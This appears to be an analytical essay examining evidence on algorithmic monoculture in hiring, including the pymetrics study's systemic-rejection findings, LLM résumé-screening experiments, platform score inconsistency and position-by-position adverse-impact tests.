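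The comparison also assumes that the 108 companies did not share a common screen. On the study's website, Bommasani and colleagues describe the baseline as accurate "in the absence of centralized algorithmic monocultures". In the paper, they reason that only some of these companies used algorithms, and that those companies probably relied on different vendors. This is plausible, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

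### How the two datasets differ

| | Pymetrics records | Synthetic applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | One real person | Several applications with the same name and a few other shared details |
| Choice of positions | The applicant's own | Random |
| End of the search | The applicant decides, perhaps after hearing results | The researchers decide |
| Outcome | A model's recommendation | Contact from the employer within 30 days |
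| Success rate | 58.2% for the average position | 23–25% |
| Several positions at one employer | Count separately | Do not occur within a composite |
| Level of job | Entry-level to director | Entry-level |
| Place | Worldwide | United States |
| Period | December 2018 to December 2022 | October 2019 to April 2021 |
| Screen | One vendor's games | An unknown mixture |

When comparing the datasets, Bommasani and colleagues discuss success rates, job level, geography and the kind of screening, but not the first three rows of the table. They return to one of those rows in their limitations, where they say that having no independent information about applicant quality "affects our finding of homogenization". This is a larger concession than it may seem, because differences in applicant quality could produce the whole pattern.

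### Lasting differences alone can produce the pattern

For illustration, we can assume that every position rejects 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the pymetrics records, and that a person's chance of rejection is the same at every position. This chance varies between people according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Given each person's chance, positions decide independently. In reality, positions differ in strictness and people do better at some than at others.

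The correlation between two decisions about the same person depends on how much the chance of rejection varies from person to person. A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in that chance. Roughly a fifth of people then have less than a 20% chance of rejection, and about 7% have more than an 80% chance.

With a beta distribution there is a simple rule for what happens next to someone whom every position has rejected so far. After *n* rejections in a row, the chance that the next position also rejects them is

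(0.418 × 0.77 + 0.23*n*) / (0.77 + 0.23*n*),

where 0.77 is one minus the correlation. The chance is 41.8% at the first position, 55% after one rejection, 64% after two and 69% after three. It rises because people with good chances drop out of the group that has had only rejections. Multiplying the four figures gives the share of people with four rejections out of four, which is 10.2%.

| Applications | Independence baseline | Lasting differences, correlation 0.23 | Pymetrics records |
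|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 10.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 4% |

The agreement at four applications proves little, because a correlation of 0.23 is the value that makes the figures agree. Ten applications are a better test, and the illustration's figure there is low, at the bottom of the plausible range for a group of only 522 people. Raising the correlation to 0.28 gives 3.9% at ten applications but 12% at four. One curve with one rejection rate does not fit both numbers perfectly, and there is no reason to expect it to.

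Still, the figures in the illustration rise from a baseline of 3% to 10%, and from almost nothing to a few per cent, without a shared algorithm. The correlation is not unusual either. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters judged résumés separately, and their judgements had a correlation of about 0.24.

### Success rates, callbacks and kinds of job

Companies contacted only about a quarter of the synthetic applicants, while pymetrics' models passed more than half of the real ones. Bommasani and colleagues say this difference does not "mechanically explain the divergent findings" because their measure already adjusts for the success rate. They are right, and they could have made a stronger argument. If people with the same correlation of 0.23 applied to four companies that each reject 76% of applicants, all four would reject 46% of them, against a baseline of 33%. That is an excess of almost 13 percentage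 points, compared with seven at pymetrics' rejection rate. If the synthetic applicants had had lasting differences, the higher rejection rate would have made those differences easier to see in percentage points.

But the adjustment accounts only for how often applicants succeed, not for differences in what counts as success. The game results and the model fully determine a pymetrics recommendation. A callback also depends on chance events, such as whether the vacancy was still open, which weaken the link between different employers' responses.

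Suppose the people in the illustration go through the same screens, and employers then contact a random 41% of those who pass. That amounts to about 24% of all applicants, much as in the experiment with synthetic applicants. The correlation between two outcomes for the same person drops from 0.23 to 0.05, and the excess at four applications falls from seven percentage points to a little over three. So even with the same people and the same screens, data on callbacks would show less than half the excess that data on screening results would. A like-for-like comparison would also need callbacks for the pymetrics applicants.

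The level and location of the jobs matter less directly. A pool that runs from school-leavers to directors, and from London to India, probably contains more varied people than a pool of entry-level applicants living near the job, and any variation that affects their results at more than one position raises systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues could have narrowed this gap by repeating their count for entry-level positions in the United States. The group would have been much smaller, because 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, 54% gave no country, and about half of the applications had no occupation code. The remaining applicants would still have been less interchangeable than the composites.

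The remaining possible explanations are that real applicants choose their positions and tend to stop applying after good news. Either can create an excess that the synthetic data could not contain, but neither is likely to explain all of it. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated applications, they drew models at random for each person from those that had screened some of the same applicants, so nobody could choose positions or stop early. Even so, it took 25 models for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Lasting differences between people, or between the ways the vendor's models assess them, must account for much of the remaining excess.

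### Where the lasting difference lies

In the illustration, each person has a single chance of rejection, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the source of that number. It could reflect a trait that the games detected and that separate employers would also have disliked. It could reflect how the person played on one occasion, because pymetrics stored and reused the results. Or it could reflect the vendor's models, if they all penalize some harmless habit of play.

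All of these would leave the same rows of rejections in the records, as expected from the general proof in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. A better-fitting curve would not help, because the curve describes how much people's chances vary but not why they vary.

The remedy depends on where the difference comes from. If it comes from the applicants themselves, moving some employers to another vendor would change little. If it comes from the stored result, pymetrics could reduce systemic rejection by letting people play again for each application, without employers changing vendors. If it comes from the models, playing again would not help, but another vendor's screen might.

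### The effect of a shared algorithm

The causal question is how many of the same applicants would have been rejected from every one of the same positions if the employers had used separate screens. For each applicant, let *R* be 1 if all the actual screens rejected that person and 0 otherwise, and let *R\** be the corresponding value under separate screens. The effect of the shared algorithm is the average of *R* − *R\** over all applicants. The records contain *R*, but nobody has observed *R\** for any of the 3.4 million people.

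The comparison has to hold each position's rejection rate fixed, or it will confuse the effect of sharing a screen with the effect of using a stricter one. The independence baseline holds these rates fixed, but it substitutes a different applicant at each position. Answering the causal question requires keeping the same applicant and changing the screen.

The illustration can show how much this matters. Suppose the systemic rejection rate at four applications is 10.2% with the shared vendor, and that separate screens would have rejected just as many people at each position, but with a different amount of overlap between the groups they rejected.

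| Correlation between separate screens | Rejected from all four positions | Effect of the shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | +7.1 points |
| 0.12 | 6.5% | +3.7 points |
| 0.23 | 10.2% | 0 |
| 0.49 | 20% | −10 points |

Only in the top row is the whole excess over the baseline the effect of the vendor. In the bottom row, the shared vendor halves systemic rejection because the alternative screeners agree with one another more than pymetrics' models do. The correlation in that row is the average agreement Kickresume found between its six recruiters. Kickresume's test probably overstates agreement, so the bottom row is an extreme case, but it shows that it is still unclear whether the shared vendor raises or lowers systemic rejection.

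"Separate screens" also needs a definition. Employers might have bought from other vendors, built their own models or had recruiters read résumés, and each alternative has its own *R\**. The data from the 108 companies in the experiment cannot determine which alternative to use because, as Bommasani and colleagues say in their limitations, they do "not represent a single alternative screening procedure". Hedden and Raghavan report that Kathleen Creel, in an unpublished manuscript, prefers that individual firms add some randomness to their decisions. A pure lottery at every position would reduce systemic rejection to the independence baseline, but it would choose people without regard to whether they could do the job.

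Creel and Hedden and Raghavan also disagree about which outcome to count. Creel holds that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a person considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant who is screened out still had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs began the season with a chance of winning the championship. They would rather count the people who end up with a job. That number cannot change while the number of jobs is fixed, a point they take from *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg's theoretical model comparing a common algorithm with separate ones across a whole market. Hedden and Raghavan allow one exception, which is that some searches may fail and leave jobs empty if every firm pursues the same few candidates. The pymetrics records contain no hires, so the outcome counted there has to be the screening decision.

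In one small part of the data, using the same model almost certainly increased double rejection. When someone applied within 330 days to two employers that used the identical model, the second result was a copy of the first. If the model rejected 41.8% of people, both employers rejected the same 41.8%. Two separate screens with a correlation of 0.23 would both have rejected 23% of them, and two independent screens 17%. Identical models therefore raise double rejection unless separate screens would have agreed perfectly. But Bommasani and colleagues say that very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so these cases can explain only a little of the excess.

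The descriptive finding still holds. Whatever its cause, the excess is useful for job seekers to know about, because a second application through the same vendor offers less of a new chance than it appears to. The excess is a reason to break up the market for screening software only if separate screens would have treated the same people better.

### How people described the result

Bommasani and colleagues word their claims more carefully in some places than in others. They write "may be" in the body of the paper, but in the introduction they call the pattern, to the best of their knowledge, "distinctive to algorithmic hiring", and say that monoculture "produces qualitatively different labor market dynamics". In their post for Stanford HAI, they write that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply", and they take the contrast with the synthetic applications to suggest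 that "market concentration matters". Bana told Smith, more loosely, that there was "something different going on" in the data from algorithmic screening, which is accurate, although much besides the algorithm also differed.

In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), co-author Dan Jurafsky says the results point to problems with a monoculture "in which every algorithm is identical". That phrase describes only the few cases in which two employers had the same model. In the simulation, even the applicant with the fewest recommendations passed 52 of the 495 models.

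The press mostly repeated the stronger versions. Lichtenberg wrote that rejection by one company "meaningfully predicts rejection by the next", which is a fair description, since a prediction need not involve a cause. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* went further, saying that a rejection "will likely be duplicated at another and another and another" if the companies use the same software. The published figures do not support "likely". Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the first position rejected about 42% of them, as the average position did, only about a quarter of those it rejected were also rejected by the other three.

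The researchers analysed records of past screening by hundreds of models that they had no part in choosing. HR Dive wrongly reported that they "used one algorithm for all positions" to study monoculture. That would have been an experiment, and readers could reasonably have taken its result as causal.

The sharpest published criticism, a recruiter's blog post titled placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study [debunk]*, objects that the paper opens with figures about HireVue, a much larger vendor, but then studies pymetrics, and so generalises from one game-based tool to a whole industry. The objection is sound, and Bommasani and colleagues make the same point in their limitations. The post is less convincing when it says that the "rejected everywhere" story barely exists in the data because 84% of people applied only once and 0.02% applied ten times. People who applied once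 cannot count for or against the hypothesis, and about 3,570 people applied four times and were rejected every time. The post also cites the simulation, in which no applicant failed every model, but that result covers 495 positions, more than anyone applies to.

Some commentators dropped the researchers' qualifications, and the blog blames them for it, but the strongest causal wording is in the researchers' own post and on their website, where a heading reads "Algorithmic monocultures in hiring yield systemic rejections".

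Harver is best placed to explain how clients used the scores, but it has not contributed to the debate. It did not respond to a request for comment for the first press report on the study, the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*. In that article, Creel said that when one vendor dominates, its "quirks or shortfalls" can spread across an entire sector. This would appear in the records as an effect of the vendor only if its models rejected people whom other screens would have passed.

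## Designs that put the same applicant before different algorithms

Measuring the effect of a shared algorithm requires two outcomes for the same person, one from the screen that employers shared and one from separate screens. Software can evaluate an applicant a second time without being influenced by the first, which a recruiter can hardly do. If a vendor has kept the data that an applicant supplied, researchers can run it through models that the applicant never encountered and compute the outcomes of these simulated applications.

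### The pymetrics simulation

Bommasani and colleagues used simulated applications to find out whether people could have avoided systemic rejection by applying more widely. Pymetrics' models are deterministic, so a person's stored game results always get the same score from the same model. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked the company to score them with all 495 applicable models. Pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years, and only 939 applicants ended up with simulated outcomes, which gave the researchers almost 465,000 decisions.

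Each of the 939 people in the sample passed at least 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that every applicant would pass at least one pymetrics model, but a sample of this size doesn't quite establish that. If 0.3% of the 3.4 million applicants, or about 10,000 people, would fail every model, the sample could still miss all of them by chance.

A person who passes 52 of the 495 models could still be rejected everywhere they apply. If that person applied to positions that used four of the models, chosen at random, the chance of failing all four would be about 64%. With ten models, it would be 33%. Some of the 52 may also screen for jobs that the person could not do or would not want.

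Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also ran a narrower simulation. For each person, they started with the models that had actually assessed that person, found everyone else those models had assessed, and added every model that had assessed any of those people. They call this the person's connected set. For example, the connected set of someone who applied only to a bank includes a consultancy's model if at least one other person applied to both. The average connected set contained 145 models.

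Let *A* be a matrix with a row for each applicant and a column for each model, with a 1 where the model assessed the applicant and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of *AᵀA* is the number of applicants that both models in a pair assessed. Multiplying an applicant's row of *A* by *AᵀA* and replacing every positive number with 1 gives that applicant's connected set.

For each number of applications *k*, the researchers drew *k* models at random from each person's connected set, leaving out anyone with fewer than *k* models. They calculated the share of people whom none of the drawn models recommended. That share fell below 0.1% at 25 models, but would have done so at 10 if the decisions had been independent.

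The figure of 10 implies that the simulated models rejected just under half of the people they scored, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.1%. If their decisions were independent, each further model would therefore roughly halve the group without a recommendation. If the first simulated model rejected about half of the people and the group only shrank to 0.1% at the 25th model, then each model after the first left, on average, about 77% of the group without a recommendation.

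The figure of 25 is fragile because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. In a single random draw, the share can be below 0.1% only if it is zero, so one or two unlucky people could move the threshold by several applications. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that different positions may use the same model, so a person may need more than 25 applications to encounter 25 models.

The connected set only roughly indicates where someone might apply, because a single person who applied to both a warehouse and a law firm is enough to link the two models. Drawing at random from 145 models probably also gives people more varied screens than they would face in a real search, where most applications would be for similar jobs. The simulation may therefore understate how often a person who keeps to one occupation would fail every screen.

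More importantly for the causal question, the simulation varies the job but not the vendor. Pymetrics built all 495 models, and they all use the same stored game results, so someone who reacted slowly on the day of the test counts as slow in every simulated application. The simulation shows that pymetrics' models differ enough for everyone in the sample to pass some of them, but not whether another vendor would have passed the people they rejected. To find that out, researchers have to keep the job the same and change the vendor.

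### One language model or many

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) kept the job the same and changed the model. They had 20 general-purpose language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, not vendors' products, rate how well each of 60 real résumés suited each of 30 real job advertisements on a scale from 1 to 10. The résumés and advertisements came from large public collections and covered three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance.

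They used the ratings to simulate firms that all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of the 60 applicants. The firms differ only in how they rank people:

- every firm uses the same language model;
- each firm uses a random model from the same company;
- each firm uses one of the five companies' latest models;
- each firm uses a random model from the whole set;
- each firm ranks people at random.

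If each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants and all firms rank them identically, 75% of applicants get no interviews, however many firms there are. If 20 firms rank applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, get none. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. The rate was somewhat higher when the models all came from one company or were all the latest versions, but these differences were small compared with the gap between using one model and using several.

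In this experiment, sharing a model excluded about 55 percentage points more of the applicants than using different models. The experiment measures both outcomes for the same people at the same strictness, unlike the comparison of real and synthetic applicants, so applicant quality cannot explain the difference. But every firm used the same model and the same job advertisement, which is the most extreme form of sharing. A vendor that trains a separate model for each client, as pymetrics usually does, should produce a smaller effect.

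The remaining 20%, or 12 of the 60 résumés, also needs careful interpretation because 40 of the 60 came from a different field from the job. Twenty sensible firms might well all decline to interview a web developer for a post in finance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable if a résumé is a poor fit.

To measure how much the models agreed beyond what an applicant's fit for the job would explain, the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. They subtracted their rating from each model's to get its error, then correlated the errors between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs of more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

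This correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. If a human rating is a point too high, subtracting it makes both models look a point too harsh, so errors in the human ratings create a correlation by themselves. If the human ratings and both models' ratings had independent errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5. The exclusion rates don't have this problem because they don't use the human ratings.

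The 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since then. If it is still true that more accurate models agree more with each other, firms using different current models would reject more of the same applicants than the firms in this experiment did.

### What happened when the simulated firms hired

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, since an interview doesn't always lead to a job. Each simulated market had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. They used a stable matching, an assignment of people to jobs in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. Half of the applicants get a job however the firms rank them, because there are always 30 vacancies. They averaged the results over 1,500 simulated markets.

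The results mostly matched the predictions of Peng and Garg's theoretical model. Exclusion at the interview stage was highest when all firms used one language model, but the applicants who were hired got jobs nearer the top of their own preference lists, because those the model ranked highly could choose among offers from many firms. As the firms' rankings became more varied, successful applicants had less choice and ended up with jobs they wanted less.

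Among the settings in which firms used language models, the firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, because they missed more of the applicants with the highest human ratings. They did best with the latest models. These agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more.

In another version, applicants differed in how many firms they applied to. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a language model. Peng and Garg count this as an advantage of a shared algorithm, because people who lack the time to apply widely lose less. But it also means that applying more does little to help someone the algorithm ranks low, much as people in the pymetrics simulation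 needed 25 models instead of 10.

### Larger tests and panels of agents

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reports a broader test, with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt. The models were similar, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person. How often this happens depends heavily on how strict the models are, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the 20% in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If firms interview a quarter of applicants, many more people will be rejected by every firm than if they interview half, even if their models agree to the same extent.

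Gorecki and Hardt also found that changing the prompt somewhat varied a single model's predictions. Kim and colleagues tried two prompts for rating résumés and found that the scores were strongly correlated. A vendor that gives each client its own prompt for one language model would therefore probably reduce systemic rejection somewhat, but less than if the clients used different models.

Some employers may instead combine several models on one panel. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied such panels using much newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6. In its hiring experiment, four AI agents rated how well a résumé suited a job. One judged subject knowledge, and the others judged experience, impact and readiness for the work. The agents then read one another's scores and reasons and rated the résumé again, for five rounds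 in total. The experiment used 200 pairs of a job and a résumé, each in 40 versions that implied different genders and ethnicities.

The agents' scores moved closer together from round to round. When the researchers instructed one agent to favour or penalise applicants based on ethnic stereotypes, the other agents picked up the bias, and it persisted after the researchers withdrew the instruction. Giving each agent a different language model did not prevent this.

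These four agents make one decision for one employer, so the experiment doesn't measure rejection across employers. But it shows that different models can lose much of their independence once they receive one another's judgments. An employer that replaces one model with a panel of four therefore doesn't give applicants four separate chances. A study of separate screens has to collect each model's score before any other model receives it.

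### Whether the same screen gives the same answer twice

Comparing vendors also requires knowing how consistently each vendor's screen scores the same input. Pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same game results, but screens based on language models may not.

Privacy International, a London campaign group, checked two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and described the check in *Humanless Resources?*. The group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (*Technical Annex*, 2026). One staff member applied to all the legal listings with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist listings.

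On Talenteria, the legal officer's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the group submitted one CV to the same listing ten times. On Manatal, eight of the technologist's ten scores were 28%, but a CV that ChatGPT wrote for the same job scored 55% on one attempt and 78% on another. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the legal officer's scores for the same scripted answers ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

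This kind of variation matters most for people near the pass mark. When Privacy International set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, two of the ten identical legal applications scored too low, while the technologist would have failed every time. The platform also applied the rule inconsistently, filing two technologist applications that scored 2.83 as rejected but not others with the same score. Researchers should therefore record what a platform does with an applicant as well as the score.

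The test was small, and the group used free trials. Talenteria has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary, particularly as models and prompts change, and pointed out that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. Researchers who compare vendors should run all the screens at about the same time, because otherwise an update could be mistaken for a difference between vendors.

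Random variation in a screen's decisions can make a shared algorithm look more harmful than it is. Suppose two firms each reject half of their applicants. Researchers run each vendor's screen once and find that two vendors' decisions about the same person have a correlation of 0.4. If they assume that one vendor's screen would always give the same person the same result, they will conclude that sharing a vendor raises the chance of rejection by both firms from 35% to 50%. But if repeat decisions by one vendor's screen have a correlation of only 0.5, sharing a vendor raises that chance only to 37.5%.

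| Screens at the two firms | Correlation | Rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 25% |
| Different vendors | 0.4 | 35% |
| Same vendor, new score each time | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Same vendor, score always repeats | 1 | 50% |

The effect of sharing is then 2.5 percentage points. It would be 15 points if the vendor scored each person once and sent the stored result to both firms, so researchers need to know whether a vendor stores its scores as well as how much they vary.

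Running each screen twice on everyone in the study would supply the missing number and show how similar the vendors' underlying judgments are. Dividing the correlation between vendors by the correlation between repeat decisions (or by the geometric mean of the two vendors' repeat correlations, if they differ) removes the effect of random variation in the decisions. In the example, 0.4/0.5 is 0.8, so the two vendors mostly favour the same people, and much of their apparent disagreement is noise.

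### Ways to isolate the vendor's effect

Five designs could come closer to measuring the effect of a shared algorithm than the existing comparison does. One design scores the same people with several screening algorithms, and Kim and colleagues carried out a laboratory version of it. The version that uses vendors' own products and the other four designs are still only proposals.

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
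|---|---|---|
| Several vendors score the same people | Systemic rejection when one vendor screens for every position and when different vendors do | Each vendor's screen is one the employer might really have used |
| Employers switch vendor | Agreement between two employers before and after one of them leaves their common vendor | Nothing else that affects agreement changed at the same time |
| Some positions share a model | Agreement between positions with one model and between positions with separate models from the same vendor | The two groups of positions are otherwise alike |
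| People retake an expired test | Agreement between decisions based on one test result and on two | The people who retake the test are comparable and have not changed |
| Synthetic applicants go to employers with known vendors | Rejection of the same résumé by employers with a common vendor and by employers with different vendors | Employers with a common vendor are not more alike in other ways |

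**Several vendors.** The most direct design would have several vendors score the same people for the same four positions, with every screen set to the same pass rate. Researchers would then compare the share of people rejected from all four positions when one vendor screens for every position with the share rejected from all four when each position has a different vendor. This is the most direct design because it produces both of the outcomes that the causal question requires. About 900 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in systemic rejection from 10.2% to 6.5%.

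Putting the same applicant before different vendors' algorithms would work best with résumés, which any vendor can read. A vendor of video interviews cannot use pymetrics' game results, so people would have to take several tests with no job at stake, and they might get tired or improve with practice. Some vendors also train their models on a client's own employees, who would have to take every vendor's test too.

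The choice of vendors also affects the result. Two vendors may build their products on the same language model, in which case their algorithms are hardly separate. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they share training data or a base model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* showed, for other kinds of model, that comparing only similar systems can hide what they have in common. The study should therefore include vendors that use different kinds of evidence about applicants.

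When an employer changes vendor, researchers can compare real hiring decisions before and after the switch. Suppose two employers share a vendor and each rejects 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 16% of the people who apply to both would be rejected by both, but the actual figure is 22%. One employer then moves to another vendor, and the figure falls to 19%. Over the same period, it falls from 22% to 21% for pairs of employers that kept their common vendor. The switch would then account for two points of the three-point fall.

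An employer may well change vendor because it is also changing whom it wants to hire, and the new test may attract different applicants. A vendor closing or withdrawing a product would provide a better comparison, because the employers would not have chosen when to switch. In either case, researchers would need records from both vendors, because an employer that leaves a vendor disappears from that vendor's records. They would also need a way to recognise the same applicant in both sets of records.

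Few people in the pymetrics records applied to two employers that used the same model, but researchers can do without such cases because the model would produce the same output for both employers from the same game results. They still need to find out how often the employers would have disagreed if each had used its own model.

Employers with very similar jobs are presumably the most likely to share a model, and they might have agreed on which applicants to reject even without sharing one. To allow for this, researchers could ask pymetrics to train a separate model for each employer on that employer's own employees, then score the same applicants with the shared and separate models. That would give a good estimate of the effect of sharing a model within one vendor. Like the original simulation, however, it would not measure the effect of sharing the vendor.

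**Retesting.** Pymetrics' stored results expire after 330 days. Comparing decisions made before and after they expire works best in a narrow window around that limit, because people have little time to change. Someone who applies again after 325 days gets a decision based on the old results, while someone who applies after 335 days has to play the games again. If agreement with the first decision drops sharply at 330 days, the stored results probably explain the higher agreement before the limit.

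Such a narrow window may include too few people, and applicants who know the rule might wait for their results to expire. An experiment would avoid both problems. Pymetrics could invite a random group of recent applicants to play again and put both sets of results through the same models. The researchers could then compare how often people fail four models when the decisions draw on one set of results and when they draw on both. People who play twice may improve with practice, so the study should also check whether scores rise on average.

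A new experiment with synthetic applicants would give each one the same résumé for every application, instead of a new work history each time, and the résumés would range from weak to strong. Researchers would send every résumé both to a group of employers that share a vendor and to a group that all use different vendors. Applicant quality would then be the same in both groups, and so would the researchers' choice of where to apply.

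The weak point is the comparison between employers. A vendor may specialise in retail or banking, so its clients may agree about applicants because they offer similar jobs. Researchers would have to match the two groups by industry and type of job, and identify each employer's vendor without relying on the name of its recruitment website. The résumés also need a consistent style. Privacy International found that both platforms scored résumés written by ChatGPT above those written by people, even when ChatGPT had left placeholders where the qualifications should be.

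Chance in callbacks would also make the effect harder to detect. Suppose the correlation between screening decisions is 0.23 when employers share a vendor and 0.12 when they use different vendors. If employers then contact a random 41% or so of the people who pass, the correlations between callbacks are only about 0.05 and 0.03. Researchers who sent each résumé to two employers in each group would need roughly 100,000 applications to detect the difference reliably. If they sent each résumé to ten employers in each group, they would need about 20,000, because ten outcomes for one résumé form 45 pairs.

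That is well below the 83,000 applications in the earlier experiment, but sending one résumé to ten clients of the same vendor could reveal the study. Changing the name each time would make detection less likely, but it would also stop the vendor from recognising the applicant and reusing a stored score, and such reuse may be part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

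## Rejection of the same groups across employers

A shared algorithm could also harm whole groups. If a vendor's models tend to give Black applicants lower scores, each client will reject more of them, even if few individuals fail every screen. The systemic rejection rate can't show this because it ignores race and sex. Detecting this harm requires a measure of the gap between groups at each position, and a baseline for how many positions would disadvantage the same group if each employer had its own screen.

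### The four-fifths rule

US regulators look for such gaps by comparing selection rates. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main enforcement agency, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*.

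A small group can fall below 0.8 by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues, following the EEOC's guidance, also require the gap to be statistically significant. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants have selection rates s₁ and s₂, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96.

Suppose a screen recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75 and *z* is about 2.5, so the position shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 40 white and 20 Black applicants, *z* is 1.1 and the gap could easily be chance. With 5,000 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 57%, *z* is 3.0 but the ratio is 0.95, so the gap is statistically significant but too small to count as adverse impact.

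### Audits made with the vendor's help

Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before a client uses it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss two earlier papers that supported the company's account. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a study that pymetrics funded, Christo Wilson and colleagues (2021) inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. In *AI for hiring in context*, Sara Kassir and colleagues (2023), who worked at pymetrics, compared selection rates for many demographic groups and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote both papers.

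Neither result rules out adverse impact at particular jobs. A model can show no gap between groups in the data used to build it and still produce one among the people who later apply for a particular position. Kassir and colleagues used real outcomes, but they reported totals across all positions and employers. Sarah Bana told HR Dive that the 2026 results surprised her because she had thought pymetrics' algorithms "would be an example of best practice".

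### Position by position

Across all positions, Pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. This impact ratio of 0.90 looks acceptable, but US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
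|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.839 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.870 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.916 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.962 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. Among Black applicants, 30.70% sent at least one application to such a position. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26%, but that is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions.

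Few positions showed adverse impact by sex, 17 against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, however, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure is higher partly because combining race and sex creates more and smaller groups, which makes the highest selection rate among them more likely to be unusually high by chance.

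Stanford HAI explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with a screen that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even without an opposite bias, as in this example:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1.00 |
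| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1.00 |

The finance screen recommends white applicants twice as often as Black applicants, but the pooled rates are equal because most Black applicants applied to the more lenient warehouse position. Pooling can also create a gap. If most Black applicants had applied to a stricter position, their pooled rate would be lower even if each screen recommended both groups at the same rate.

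### How the average ratio differs from the pooled one

The average impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants is lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates. Bommasani and colleagues call it a "microaverage across positions" and give no formula, but they probably averaged the positions' ratios with more weight on positions that had more applicants. A microaverage usually adds up the underlying counts first, which would give 0.90 for Black applicants and exactly 1 for white applicants, not 0.962. A simple average over positions does not fit either, because the ratios they print for each occupational group average 0.843 when weighted by the number of positions.

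This average tends to fall below 1 for every group because each position's ratio compares a group with the group that did best for that position, so even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, average 0.962. Part of the gap between 0.839 and 1 therefore reflects the changing comparison group.

### Which positions the researchers could test

If no screen treated the groups differently, about 39 of the 772 positions would still show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the significant results. It ranks the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest, where the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large by chance. It then finds the last test in this order whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × rank/772, and counts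 that test and all those before it as significant. The limit is about 0.00006 for the first test and 0.0065 for the hundredth.

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 82 after it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

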